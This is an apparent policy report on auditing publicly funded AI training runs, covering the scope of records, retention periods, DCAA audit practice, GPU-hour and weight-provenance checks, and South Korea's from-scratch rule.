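Suppose a state gives a developer 2.21 million GPU-hours for pretraining, when a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The developer then spends 0.8 million GPU-hours of its own on later training to turn the model into a useful assistant, so the state has paid for 73% of the 3.01 million hours. The developer releases the assistant as a chat product, licenses a version to a bank, and trains a smaller, cheaper model on the assistant's outputs, and two years later the funding agency sends an auditor.

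The auditor's access depends on how the award defines a pertinent record, and the table compares three possible readings. The 73% share does not itself give the auditor any access, just as the 98% share did not help DCAA at the shipyard.

| Record | Narrow reading: spending only | Middle reading: the funded model wherever it runs | Broad reading: safety practices as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the 2.21 million public hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
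| Logs of the developer's own 0.8 million hours | Only if they help verify a charge or a promised contribution | Yes | Yes |
| Version, test results and incidents of the chat product | No | Yes | Yes |
| License to the bank | Only if the developer must report the income | License terms and model version | Yes |
| Smaller model | No | Which outputs it learned from; more only if the award says so | Yes |
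| Safety reviews of unrelated models | No | No | Yes |

The narrow reading is the closest to the court rulings. The auditor checks that the public computing hours went into the promised pretraining run, using methods that government accountants already know, and records about the developer's customers and other products stay private. But a developer can use every hour as agreed and still break a promise about safety testing or the use of the model. Spending records also have limited value when the state gives computing time instead of money.

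On the middle reading, the auditor can examine records about any model that contains the funded weights. Later training altered the pretrained weights but did not replace them, so the chat product and the bank's version both contain what the state paid for. This resembles the line in Merck, because the funded model is an identifiable product, and records about it can be separated from records about the company in general. For example, the auditor could compare the version the bank received with the version the developer tested.

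Developers can object that this turns help with one phase of training into lasting supervision of a commercial product. The public share would also fall from 73% to 17% if the developer later trained the same model for another 10 million hours at its own expense. An award could end access once the share drops below a set level, but the developer would then have a reason to inflate its own hours. A fixed end date is simpler and harder to manipulate.

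The smaller model is the hardest part of the case because it contains none of the funded weights. One reason to include it is that it may have inherited many of the larger model's abilities and faults. But a customer could also train a model on the assistant's outputs, and few people would say that the customer had accepted a state audit by doing so. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to show the auditor that it used the outputs and for what purpose, and to give fuller access only if the smaller model replaces the funded one in a product the award covers.

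The broad reading would help auditors find weaknesses in shared systems, which they could miss if they were allowed to look only at the funded model. One security team usually protects all of a company's weights, and the same managers decide which models to release. But this reading, like the government's argument about pooled money in Merck, has no natural limit. It could also be far out of proportion to the award. At the end of 2025, 2.21 million H100-hours would have been less than an hour and a half of OpenAI's total computing capacity, based on Epoch AI's estimate of that capacity. A frontier developer would be unlikely to open all its safety work to the state in return for that much computing time.

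The middle reading is therefore the best default for most awards. If a state wants to inspect the safety practices of whole companies, a general law is better because it would also cover developers that take no public money. The award can still include specific company-wide practices that the funded model depends on, such as the procedure for storing its weights. US grant rules partly support this approach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial management* section calls for recipients to have records that document compliance with the terms of the award. If those terms include a safety test, the developer can hardly argue that the test results are unrelated to the award.

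### Records the developer must keep

An auditor cannot read what the developer never recorded or has already deleted, so the award has to list the records the developer must create and keep. The retention periods below are suggestions. The "long period" ends two years after the developer withdraws the last product that contains the funded weights, or ten years after the award ends, whichever comes first.

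| Record | Why an auditor needs it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations: model design, training settings and code version | They show what the developer set out to train | Long period |
| Run logs: each job's owner, purpose, chips and running time | They show where the GPU-hours went and which runs failed | Job summaries for the long period; minute-by-minute readings for three years |
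| Checkpoints: the final pretrained model and every released version | A later tester can run them and compare versions | Long period |
| Hashes of intermediate checkpoints | They show whether a file has changed since training | Long period for hashes; the checkpoints themselves until the agency accepts the final report |
| Data manifests: each dataset's source, license, version and filtering | They show whether the developer used only permitted data | Long period |
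| Test results, including failed tests, with the model version and test settings | They show what the developer knew before release | Long period |
| Incident reports and the response to each incident | They show whether the safeguards worked in use | Long period, or three years after the case closes if that is later |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It takes up almost no space, but nobody can rebuild or test a model from it, so the developer still has to keep the most important checkpoints in full. Keeping data manifests is more practical than keeping the data itself, which can be enormous and which the developer may have to delete under a license or privacy law. Failed tests belong on the list because a developer could otherwise repeat a test until the model passed and keep only the last result.

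US awards usually require developers to keep records for three years. That is enough for a chat product whose developer replaces the model every year, but it can be too short for a model built into another company's systems. Suppose the developer in the invented case files its final report in June 2027 and signs a five-year license with the bank in January 2028. It could delete its training records in June 2030, while the bank would keep using the model until January 2033. If the model began to give customers harmful advice in 2031, it might be impossible to establish whether the developer had seen the problem in its original tests.

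Contract clauses usually start the audit period at final payment, but an award of free computing time may involve no payment. The period for such an award should start on a date that is sure to exist, such as the day the agency accepts the final report.

Under US grants, the three years run from the final financial report, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Record retention requirements*. Agencies may not freely impose longer periods, but they can extend the period by written notice. An agency that funds a training run should send this notice before the developer clears its storage. It should also check the current wording of the grant rules, because they may have changed. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a broad rewrite that the White House budget office proposed that month, and NGMA's *Takeaways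 On Proposed Updates to the Uniform Guidance* (2026) gives October 1 as the target date.

The agency could avoid some of these problems by storing copies itself, but developers have reason to resist. The public could then request those copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and the developer would have to rely on the act's exemptions. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1980 that the act does not cover a grant recipient's data if no federal agency has obtained them. It is therefore safer for the developer to keep the files and give the agency their hashes during training. An auditor who later opens a file can check it against its hash to confirm that it is the original.

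### Elements of a clause for AI training

None of this requires a new legal theory, but the agency has to settle the details before it hands over the computing time. A suitable clause could define a pertinent record as one that helps show how the recipient used the support, what model resulted, where that model now runs, or whether the recipient kept a specific promise in the award. It should also cover these points:

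- Which models count. The clause should include every version that contains the funded weights and say separately how it treats models trained on their outputs.
- Which records the recipient must create and keep, for how long, and from what date.
- Who may see them, including any model-testing body such as CAISI.
- What the auditor may do. Reading a test report, interviewing the engineer who wrote it and running the model are different rights, and the clause should grant each one expressly.
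- Access to the recipient's other computing logs where they help verify the use of public hours. The recipient could hide the names of unrelated projects unless the auditor finds a discrepancy.
- Internal safety reviews. The recipient should list those that concern the funded model and produce them on request, and the agency should use them only to assess the recipient's controls and its compliance with the award.
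- Flow-down terms for records held by cloud companies and licensees.
- Limits on private auditors. The U.S. Code already requires those who audit defense costs to use confidential data only for the purposes in their contract, and forbids them to use it to compete for other work.
- Repeated audits. Defense agencies must sometimes accept another agency's audit of indirect costs from the past year, and a similar rule would spare AI developers from answering the same questions twice.
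- An end date for access that matches the retention period, with an extension for any audit or dispute still open.

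## How defense contract auditors work

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) has audited defense contractors since 1965 and has dealt with problems that an auditor of AI developers would also face. Many of the contractors are large and technical, they mix government work with private work, and their staff know much more about the work than the auditor does. DCAA publishes its working methods in its Contract Audit Manual, so outsiders can follow an audit step by step.

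The incurred cost audit, which examines costs a contractor has already charged, is the kind of audit closest to checking a training run. A contractor whose contracts repay its costs submits one claim a year covering all those contracts. For each cost, the auditor asks whether the contract and the purchasing rules permit it (allowable), whether it belongs to the contract (allocable), and whether a prudent business would have paid it (reasonable). In a training contract, lobbying would not be allowable, chip time spent on another product would not be allocable, and chips rented at twice the market price would probably not be reasonable. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) also audits price proposals before the government signs a contract, companies' accounting systems, and claims for cancelled work.

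### Which claims DCAA audits

DCAA audits only some of the claims it receives. It sorts claims mainly by the amount of auditable cost they contain, according to the manual's chapter on incurred costs (DCAA, 2025).

| Auditable costs in the year's claim | When DCAA audits |
|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | Every year |
| Over $500 million, up to $1 billion | At least every second year |
| Over $250 million, up to $500 million | At least every fourth year |
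| $100 million to $250 million | At least every fifth year |
| $5 million to $100 million | If the claim is risky or comes up in a random draw |
| Under $5 million | If it comes up in a random draw; a risky claim also needs a senior manager's approval |

A claim counts as risky if the company's last audit found significant problems or if a government official has raised a serious concern. A claim above $5 million also counts as risky if the company's accounting system failed a review. Low-risk claims below $100 million have a 0.5% to 10% chance of being audited, according to GAO. If a claim isn't drawn for audit, DCAA sends a short memo about it to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government.

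### The steps of an audit

DCAA has 60 days to check that a claim is complete, and it must finish the audit within one year of receiving a complete claim. The auditor first asks the contracting officer about any concerns, reads earlier audits of the company and assesses where errors are most likely. DCAA then sends the company a letter with a description of the audit and an estimated date for the report.

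At the opening meeting (the entrance conference), the auditor explains the audit plan and the types of records needed. The company explains its claim and how it arrived at the figures, and names a contact person and a substitute. However, DCAA (2025) tells auditors not to accept a rule that all requests must be in writing or go through one person, because this would slow them down. The auditor also visits the offices and plants where the contract work is done.

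Auditors usually start by requesting records informally. The auditor should ask for a specific document, such as the payroll register for a certain pay period, instead of "payroll data", and should be ready to explain the need for it. An auditor who does not know which records exist can ask for a list. In the manual's opening chapter, DCAA (2024) counts repeated delays, limits on copying and a refusal to let auditors query a database as denials of access. If a company withholds pertinent records, the auditor may have to qualify the report's opinion, and DCAA can escalate the dispute, in some cases as far as a subpoena. Auditors do not sign nondisclosure agreements, since federal law already forbids them to reveal a company's confidential data.

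The auditor then tests the claim by checking that its totals match the company's books and tracing individual charges back to invoices, timesheets and payments. Auditors also observe work areas and ask employees how they record their time. They may pick out the largest or most unusual transactions, or draw a random sample and apply its error rate to all transactions of that kind.

Engineers and other specialists help auditors with questions outside accounting, such as whether a job needed as much labor or material as the contractor proposed. In a joint review, the auditor meets the specialists before the opening meeting so they can help decide what data to request. DCAA's manual covers this help in a separate appendix.

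The auditor discusses possible findings with the company during the work, partly to catch misunderstandings. At the end, the auditor gives the draft results to the company and the contracting officer at the same time, holds a closing meeting, and includes the company's reply in the report. If the company corrects its claim during the audit, the report still lists the errors in the original. For price proposals, however, the auditor discusses only the facts with the company, because the auditor's conclusions would reveal the government's bargaining position.

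The contracting officer receives the final report and decides what to do about it. The auditor may help explain the findings or support the negotiations.

### An invented audit with numbers

Suppose a company trains a model for the Defense Department under a cost-reimbursement contract, its only government work, and claims $8.1 million for the year. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) would normally audit a claim of this size only if it were randomly selected. But the contracting officer has warned DCAA that the company trains its own product on the same rented chips, so DCAA audits the claim.

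The auditor first calculates how large an error would matter, using the manual's formula:

Materiality threshold = $5,000 × (total claim ÷ $100,000)^0.75

Here the division gives 81, and 81 to the power of 0.75 is 27, so the threshold is $135,000, or 1.7% of the claim. The percentage falls as claims grow, from 5% of a $100,000 claim to 0.5% of a $1 billion claim. The auditor must test every cost category above the threshold and leaves out the company's $100,000 of travel, which is below it. To choose accounts within the larger categories, the auditor uses a threshold 20% to 80% lower, in this case $67,500.

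The largest category is chip rental, with 400 invoices worth $4.2 million. The auditor draws 40 at random, worth $420,000, and compares them with the usage logs. According to the logs, $16,800 of this computing time, or 4%, went to the company's own product. Another invoice, for $10,500, or 2.5%, has no supporting records. At these rates, the 400 invoices would include $168,000 of computing time for the company's own product and $105,000 in charges without records. A real auditor would also calculate the margin of error, which is wide for a sample of 40.

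Timesheets and interviews support the $2 million claimed for engineers' pay. The auditor finds that the company bought one of the data licenses, for $40,000, after the contract's end date.

The company has $2.8 million of overhead, or shared costs, which it divides in proportion to engineers' pay. The contract accounts for $2 million of the company's $4 million in engineers' pay, so it is charged half of the overhead, or $1.4 million. The auditor finds $100,000 of lobbying costs in the overhead. Removing them lowers the contract's charge by $50,000.

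After seeing the draft, the company finds the missing invoice records, so the auditor drops that finding. The company also argues that half of the computing time logged under its own product was spent testing code needed for the contract. The auditor cannot confirm this from the logs and keeps the finding, but includes the argument in the report. The contracting officer asks a government engineer, who agrees with the company.

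| Cost | Claimed | Questioned in the draft | Questioned in the report | Disallowed by the contracting officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental: company's own product | $4,200,000 for all chip rental | $168,000 | $168,000 | $84,000 |
| Chip rental: missing records | Included above | $105,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Engineers' pay | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Data licenses | $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
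| Overhead | $1,400,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Travel | $100,000 | Not tested | Not tested | $0 |
| Total | $8,100,000 | $363,000 | $258,000 | $174,000 |

DCAA would later record the $174,000 as savings. Its incurred cost audits cost an average of about $385,000 each in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, according to estimates GAO reviewed. Many of those audits covered far larger companies, so this one would probably cost less. But a small audit can easily cost more than it recovers, which is one reason to audit most small claims only if they are randomly selected.

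### Resident offices

DCAA has permanent offices on the premises of the largest contractors it audits. It opens one where there is enough continuous work for a full-time team with its own manager. In fiscal 2024, about 130 of its 220 offices shared a site with a contractor, according to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). Four directorates of about 300 employees each dealt only with the biggest companies, such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In October 2025, DCAA began to merge them into new directorates for air, land and sea.

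Resident auditors learn how a company makes decisions and keeps its books, so they need less time to prepare for each audit. No clause expressly entitles them to a desk at the company, but DCAA infers the right from the standard audit clause, which requires the contractor to open its plants to inspection and make its records available at its office. If the company objects, the contracting officer has to enforce the right.

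Auditors who work in a company's building for years may become reluctant to challenge it. DCAA lets them agree informally on practical matters, such as whom to contact before an audit, but forbids them to sign any agreement about access. They must also tell the company that they will ignore any informal arrangement that interferes with an audit. These rules protect access to records more than they protect an auditor's judgment from friendship or habit.

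### Who can overrule an auditor

A supervisor at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) reviews the evidence and the draft, and the manager of the local office usually approves the report. The agency answers to the Defense Department's chief financial officer and is separate from the offices that buy weapons and services. A contracting officer can ask DCAA to cancel an audit or narrow its scope, but DCAA is not allowed to agree if the purpose is to avoid an unfavorable opinion.

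The contracting officer can still reject the findings. DCAA's role is mostly advisory, although it can suspend or disapprove costs that a contractor bills under a cost-reimbursement contract. The contractor can appeal, and the contracting officer makes the final determination.

A contracting officer must discuss a disagreement with the DCAA auditor and give reasons in writing if the price proposal is worth at least $10 million and the officer plans to uphold DCAA's objections to less than 75% of the costs it questioned. DCAA's managers then have three business days to ask the officer's superiors to review the decision. If the two sides still disagree, the dispute can go up to the department's senior leaders. DCAA's director may raise smaller disputes in the same way, for example if they could set a precedent.

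Many contracting officers work for the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which administers contracts after award. DCMA sends risky or controversial decisions to a board of review. If DCAA has issued a report on the matter, DCMA must invite the auditor, but only as an adviser. DCMA (2022) requires staff to track DCAA's findings until the findings are resolved, so a contracting officer cannot ignore a report.

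### Size and reported savings

According to the Defense Contract Audit Agency's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis*, the agency (DCAA) had 3,778 authorized personnel, about 89% of them auditors, and $707.9 million in funding in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It issued 2,480 audit reports and 7,047 memos, examined $788.4 billion in costs and reported $5.3 billion in savings, or about $7.60 for every dollar it spent.

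The $788.4 billion total overstates how much DCAA audited in depth, because it includes costs covered only by memos. It counts both proposed and past costs, so the same contract can enter the total more than once over the years. The fiscal 2024 total of $599.8 billion also included $133 billion that DCAA had estimated for audits of business systems and accounting practices.

DCAA counts savings when a contracting officer acts on an audit, for example by disallowing a cost or negotiating a lower price. Most of a year's savings therefore come from audits of earlier years. The fiscal 2024 total of $5.1 billion included an estimated $1.7 billion for the effect of audits of business systems and accounting practices. Without this estimate, the return would fall from about $7.20 to about $4.80 per dollar spent. DCAA reported savings of $3.0 billion to $3.7 billion a year in the previous four years,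 so the estimate accounts for the apparent jump.

Savings on price proposals are also hard to interpret. A contractor that expects DCAA to challenge its price can ask for more at the start, and the later reduction still counts as savings. DCAA's calculation also leaves out companies' audit costs, which GAO notes the agency does not track.

However, the total leaves out costs that companies withdraw before the government pays. In fiscal 2024, contractors removed $4.2 billion from 1,229 claims. DCAA presents this as evidence of deterrence, but it is hard to know how much of that money the government would have paid without an audit.

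Contractors' advisers argue that many of DCAA's findings are weak. One law firm, writing on LexBlog, points out that contracting officers upheld less than half of the findings by value in fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2024 they upheld 48.9% overall and 31.4% in incurred cost audits. Some of the rejected findings may have been wrong, but contracting officers also compromise to settle a contract, so the rate does not directly measure the auditors' accuracy.

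Redstone GCI's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Incurred Cost Audit Findings* describes a case in which the auditor tested 40 transactions and found no unallowable costs in the 38 that had documents. The auditor questioned the other two solely because their documents were missing. The consultancy objects that the auditor gave no reason to think the government was at risk. The objection has some merit, but a rule that excused missing documents would reward companies for losing them. An auditor of GPU logs would also have to decide whether to treat missing records as a finding.

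### The quality failures of 2008 and 2009

In July 2008 GAO reported on three DCAA locations in California that it had investigated after complaints to its hotline. It found that supervisors had dropped findings and changed audit opinions without enough evidence, and that some working papers did not support the reports. Contractors and defense buying officials had improperly influenced what some audits covered and concluded. Some DCAA managers had tried to keep their staff from talking to the investigators.

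GAO then reviewed 69 audits and other cost-related assignments from offices in several parts of the country. In September 2009 it reported that 65 of them had serious deficiencies, such as too little testing, poor supervision and a lack of independence. DCAA withdrew 80 audit reports in connection with GAO's work. GAO attributed the problems partly to a management culture that valued the number of reports more than their quality.

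The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) had a detailed manual and strong access rights throughout this period. Its auditors could get the records, but some lacked the time or the support from their managers to reach a sound conclusion. The Government Accountability Office could show this because it could examine DCAA's working papers. An agency that audits AI developers should give an outside body the same access to its own files.

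### The backlog

By the end of fiscal 2011, DCAA had more than 20,000 incurred cost audits waiting. Some of the claims dated from 1996, and hundreds of billions of dollars were unsettled. The backlog kept the Defense Department from closing the contracts and left DCAA with fewer people for other audits.

DCAA responded by focusing on large and risky claims, sampling far fewer of the low-risk ones, and combining several years of a company's claims into one audit. It missed its target of clearing the backlog by 2016. Congress increased the pressure by barring DCAA from auditing incurred costs for civilian agencies until it had cleared the older cases, and later by setting the one-year limit. By the end of fiscal 2018, DCAA had largely eliminated the backlog. Its officials mainly credit risk-based sampling, which GAO found began before the agency started hiring private accountants for some of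 these audits.

DCAA therefore cleared much of the backlog by deciding not to audit. In January 2020 it raised the threshold for mandatory yearly audits from $250 million to $1 billion. In fiscal 2024 it completed 530 incurred cost audits and issued 3,058 memos on such claims. Auditing fewer claims was probably sensible because it freed staff for harder work. Audits of business systems, accounting practices and certified pricing data rose from fewer than 300 a year in fiscal 2018 and 2019 to 650 in 2022. But nobody knows how many errors remain in the claims DCAA did not examine.

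DCAA's report for fiscal 2024 still listed 19 audits that had been pending for more than a year, some of them because of litigation. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 caused new delays, but DCAA had largely caught up by the time the accounting firm GRF published *Reorganized and Refocused*, its guide to the agency. A backlog would do more damage in AI, because a developer could delete its logs and old checkpoints long before an auditor arrived.

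### What carries over to AI

DCAA could audit the costs of some AI awards. The Energy Department, one of its largest civilian customers, can use other transaction agreements for AI projects. DCAA has several audit programs for these agreements and updated one in December 2025. If a developer claimed to have spent $5 million on chips as its share of a project, DCAA could check the claim much as it checks any other contractor's costs.

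Defense contract auditors' practice of requesting specific records would work well for a training run. A request for "the job log of this cluster for March" is harder to dispute than a request for "all training records". Auditors of AI developers should also be able to speak to engineers directly and query the logging database, because a developer that supplies only prepared summaries controls what the auditors can discover.

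Resident auditors make sense only where the work is continuous. A company that receives public chips for six months does not need a permanent audit office. But a state that buys 10,000 GPUs for several developers could station a small team at the data center to compare the logs with the machines every week. DCAA has some experience with physical checks of this kind. When it inspected government property that contractors held under 30 contracts, it found the records were only 70% accurate.

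Timing is a bigger problem because an incurred cost audit took DCAA an average of 204 days in fiscal 2024, longer than a six-month round of the Korean tournament. By the time an audit of that length ended, the ministry would already have handed out the next round's chips. DCAA also gets a higher return from early checks. In fiscal 2024, its audits of price proposals returned $11.70 per dollar, compared with $3.50 for incurred cost audits. For an AI award, the equivalent would be to test the developer's logging system before training starts, much as DCAA can review a company's accounting system before a contract begins.

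Random sampling suits job logs, which contain thousands of similar entries, but DCAA's dollar thresholds would be a poor way to choose which developers to audit. The Korean support of about $30 million per team would fall in the range where a low-risk claim has at most a 10% chance of an audit, no matter how capable the resulting model was. An AI auditor should also consider what the model can do and who will use it.

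Materiality has similar limits. For $30 million of support, DCAA's formula would give a threshold of about $360,000, or 1.2%. The same percentage of the 4.4 million GPU-hours that each Korean team could receive is about 53,000 hours, enough to adapt a large model for a new purpose. A funding agency might accept an error of that size in the accounts but still want to know about the adapted model. For some safety promises, no margin of error is acceptable. If a developer promised to keep the weights secret, a single stolen copy would be a serious failure, and an auditor who sampled 40 of 10,000 file transfers would probably miss it.

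The separation between auditors and decision-makers would also work well for publicly funded AI training. A body other than the funding ministry should write the findings. The ministry can then decide whether to stop the support, since that decision also involves industrial policy and national security. But it should have to give written reasons for rejecting a serious finding, and the auditor should be able to appeal to someone more senior. DCAA's low rate of upheld findings shows that decisions can differ greatly from audit reports.

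An AI auditor cannot rely on a body of settled rules as DCAA does. DCAA's auditors apply cost principles that companies, courts and agencies have argued over for decades, yet contracting officers still reject about half of the auditors' findings by value. No comparable rules define a reasonable number of failed training runs or an adequate test for dangerous abilities. An auditor can confirm that a promised test took place, but judging its quality requires an AI specialist.

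DCAA also depends on engineers elsewhere in the government. It can verify what a contractor paid for a missile part, but engineers decide whether the missile works. The Defense Department assesses contractors' cybersecurity under a separate program. A ministry that funds AI training may have no such engineers to call on. Its auditors could establish that a developer used 500,000 GPU-hours on a failed run, but they would need outside help to tell whether the run was an honest experiment, the result of carelessness, or work on another product.

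## Checking what was trained with public computing time

An auditor can check what a developer trained with public GPU-hours in four steps: compare the hours granted with the hours logged, compare the logged hours with the model the developer declared, find out where the model's weights came from, and check the list of training data. Comparing hours requires little more than logs and arithmetic, but tracing weights requires AI specialists and is the step that led to public disputes in South Korea and Japan.

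### Hours granted and hours logged

Suppose a state grants a developer round-the-clock use of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The grant comes to 1,024 × 90 × 24 = 2,211,840 GPU-hours. The auditor multiplies each job's running time by the number of chips it occupied and adds up the results. A job that held 512 chips for ten days, for example, used 122,880 GPU-hours.

The total will normally fall short of the grant, because chips stand idle between jobs and sometimes break down. How much idle time the state pays for depends on the rental terms. In a July 2024 call for its GENIAC program, Japan's economy ministry offered developers one option under which the cloud company charged for the whole rental period, even when the chips were idle (METI, 2024). The developer also had to keep the same number of machines throughout, so some idle time was likely. An invoice under these terms includes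 the idle hours, so the auditor needs the job logs to separate them out. A developer that keeps its own logs can alter them, so the auditor should also get the machine operator's records.

### From hours to a declared model

The next step is to estimate how many hours the declared model should have taken. A common approximation is:

Training operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count in this calculation. An auditor who counted all the parameters could overestimate the computation several times over.

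If the developer declares a model with 30 billion active parameters and 8 trillion training tokens, training took about 6 × 30 billion × 8 trillion = 1.44 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs are slower because the chips wait for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilization (the share of peak speed that a run achieves), each chip does about 396 trillion operations a second, and the run takes 1.01 million GPU-hours.

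That leaves 1.20 million hours of the grant. The developer may have spent them on small experiments, failed runs, later training, or generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. It may also have trained a model it did not declare. At the same utilization, 1.20 million hours would be enough to train a second model with 30 billion active parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens.

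The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization:

| Assumed utilization | GPU-hours for the declared model | GPU-hours left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.02 million | 0.19 million |
| 30% | 1.35 million | 0.86 million |
| 40% | 1.01 million | 1.20 million |
| 50% | 0.81 million | 1.40 million |

The declared model accounts for the whole grant if the training run achieved about 18% of the chips' peak speed. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to claim that its run was inefficient. The calculation also depends on the number format, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

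The auditor can measure the training speed instead of assuming it. At 40% utilization, the 1,024 chips would process about 2.25 million tokens a second and finish the declared run in 41 days. Training software usually logs this speed, and the auditor can ask the developer to run the same code for an hour on the same machines to check whether the speed matches. The auditor should then be able to account for most of the remaining hours from the job logs. Experiments tend to show up as many short jobs on a few chips, and failed runs end in an error or a restart. If a job labeled "experiment" occupied most of the chips for weeks and saved regular checkpoints, the auditor should ask for a fuller explanation and for access to one of those checkpoints.

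Published figures allow a rough check of a real model. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes the model that the start-up Upstage entered in the first round of the Korean tournament. It has 12 billion active parameters, and Upstage prepared about 19.7 trillion tokens for pretraining, which implies about 1.42 × 10^24 operations. The company planned for three months on 480 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 1.04 million GPU-hours. If the run took that long, each chip averaged about 380 trillion operations a second, or about 17% of a B200's 16-bit peak of roughly 2,250 trillion. At 40% of peak, pretraining would have taken about 38 days.

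This gap is not evidence of wrongdoing, since three months was a target and models of this type, which send each token to a few of many specialized parts called experts, often use chips less efficiently than simpler models do. But the design experiments in the technical report would explain little of the gap. Upstage tested ideas by training a prototype with 1 billion active parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, which takes less than 200 GPU-hours per test at 40% utilization. An auditor would need the job logs to tell whether the chips were slow, idle or busy with something else.

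### Where the weights came from

The arithmetic cannot show whether a developer started from someone else's model. If the award requires training from scratch, the developer must start with random weights, and a few tests can help confirm that it did.

The easiest way to check whether a model was trained from scratch is to look at the start of its training log. The log records the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the number of tokens in its vocabulary. For Solar Open, with 196,608 tokens, that is about 12.2. If a model starts from trained weights and keeps its original vocabulary, its loss starts much lower. The auditor can confirm the figure by running the earliest checkpoint.

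The model's configuration file lists its design, such as the number of layers and the size of each. A match with another model shows that the developer borrowed the design, which many awards would allow. The auditor can then compare the two models' weights, since a matching design doesn't prove that the developer borrowed those too.

The usual measure for comparing weights is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely they point the same way, from 0% for unrelated directions to 100% for the same direction. Most of a model's weights are in large tables that start as random numbers centered on zero. Two independently trained models should therefore have a similarity close to zero in these tables, and a high figure is strong evidence of copying. A low figure does not rule out copying, because a copier can reorder a model's internal units without changing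 how it behaves. Further training also changes the weights, although *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not enough to hide a stolen model.

The most demanding test is to repeat part of the training. The auditor loads a checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint the developer saved, since rounding differences usually prevent an exact match. Repeating 1% of the run in the example would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, so an agency that wants this test should reserve the hours in the award.

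### The data manifest

An auditor can pick datasets at random from the manifest, open the files, and compare them with the licenses and purchase records. This is easiest for data the state supplied. According to Kan and colleagues, the government spent about $45 million on data in the first round of the Korean tournament, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams shared.

The manifest also helps verify the number of tokens, which a developer could exaggerate to explain away missing computing hours. If the files contain 18 terabytes of text and the model's vocabulary averages 4.5 bytes per token, they hold 4 trillion tokens. A developer that declared 8 trillion would have had to train on the data twice, and its logs should show the repetition.

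About 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's pretraining tokens, or 23%, were synthetic. The manifest should list such data separately and name the model that generated it and the license it came with. Otherwise a developer could train heavily on a foreign model's output without copying any of its weights, and the weight comparisons would not reveal it.

### South Korea's rule on training from scratch

South Korea's science ministry wanted a model that the country could keep developing and running without depending on anyone abroad. According to Digital Today, its call for teams defined an independent model as one developed in Korea from design through pretraining, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Teams could use open-source software and ideas, but they had to initialize and train the weights themselves. They also had to follow licenses and disclose what they had borrowed.

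The first accusation under this rule came from outside the government. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Psionic AI, claimed online that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the values inside a model within a stable range. Some parts were 96.8% similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

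Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed the model's training logs and checkpoints. Digital Today reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online. Kim argued that LayerNorm parameters are similar in most language models, so a high similarity score means little.

Simple arithmetic shows that Kim's argument is sound. LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1, while most weights start near zero. Two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.18, have a cosine similarity of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.18²), or about 97%. One could therefore expect Ko's figure from two models with no common origin.

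Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. The LayerNorm parameters make up about 0.0004% of the model, which fits its published design, but Kim also claimed that the other 99.9996% was completely different. Comparing 0.0004% of a model can't show whether the rest is different. Kim also pointed out that the two models had about 80,000 vocabulary entries in common, or 41% of Solar Open's. The overlap is 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. Both figures are below the 70% that Kim described as typical of related vocabularies, but a developer can replace the vocabulary of a model it has copied. The logs and checkpoints were better evidence because they covered the training.

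On January 3, Ko apologized to Kim and others for the sudden accusation and explained that alerting the public quickly, before further checks, had seemed right. Science minister Baek Kyung-hoon praised the debate and thanked both sides. The session settled the matter for most people, but it was not an audit, because Upstage organized it and chose the evidence while trying to keep its own place in the tournament.

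### Naver Cloud's removal

The ministry's own evaluation began two days later. A committee of ten outside experts from companies, universities and research institutes read the five teams' technical reports and the log files of their training runs, partly to judge whether the models were independent. The ministry had planned to drop one team, but on January 15 it dropped two: NC AI, which had the lowest score, and Naver Cloud, which was among the top four.

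Naver had used image and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate network that turns pictures or sound into numbers the main language model can use. The license allowed Naver to use the encoders, but Naver had kept their trained weights. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model had to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data.

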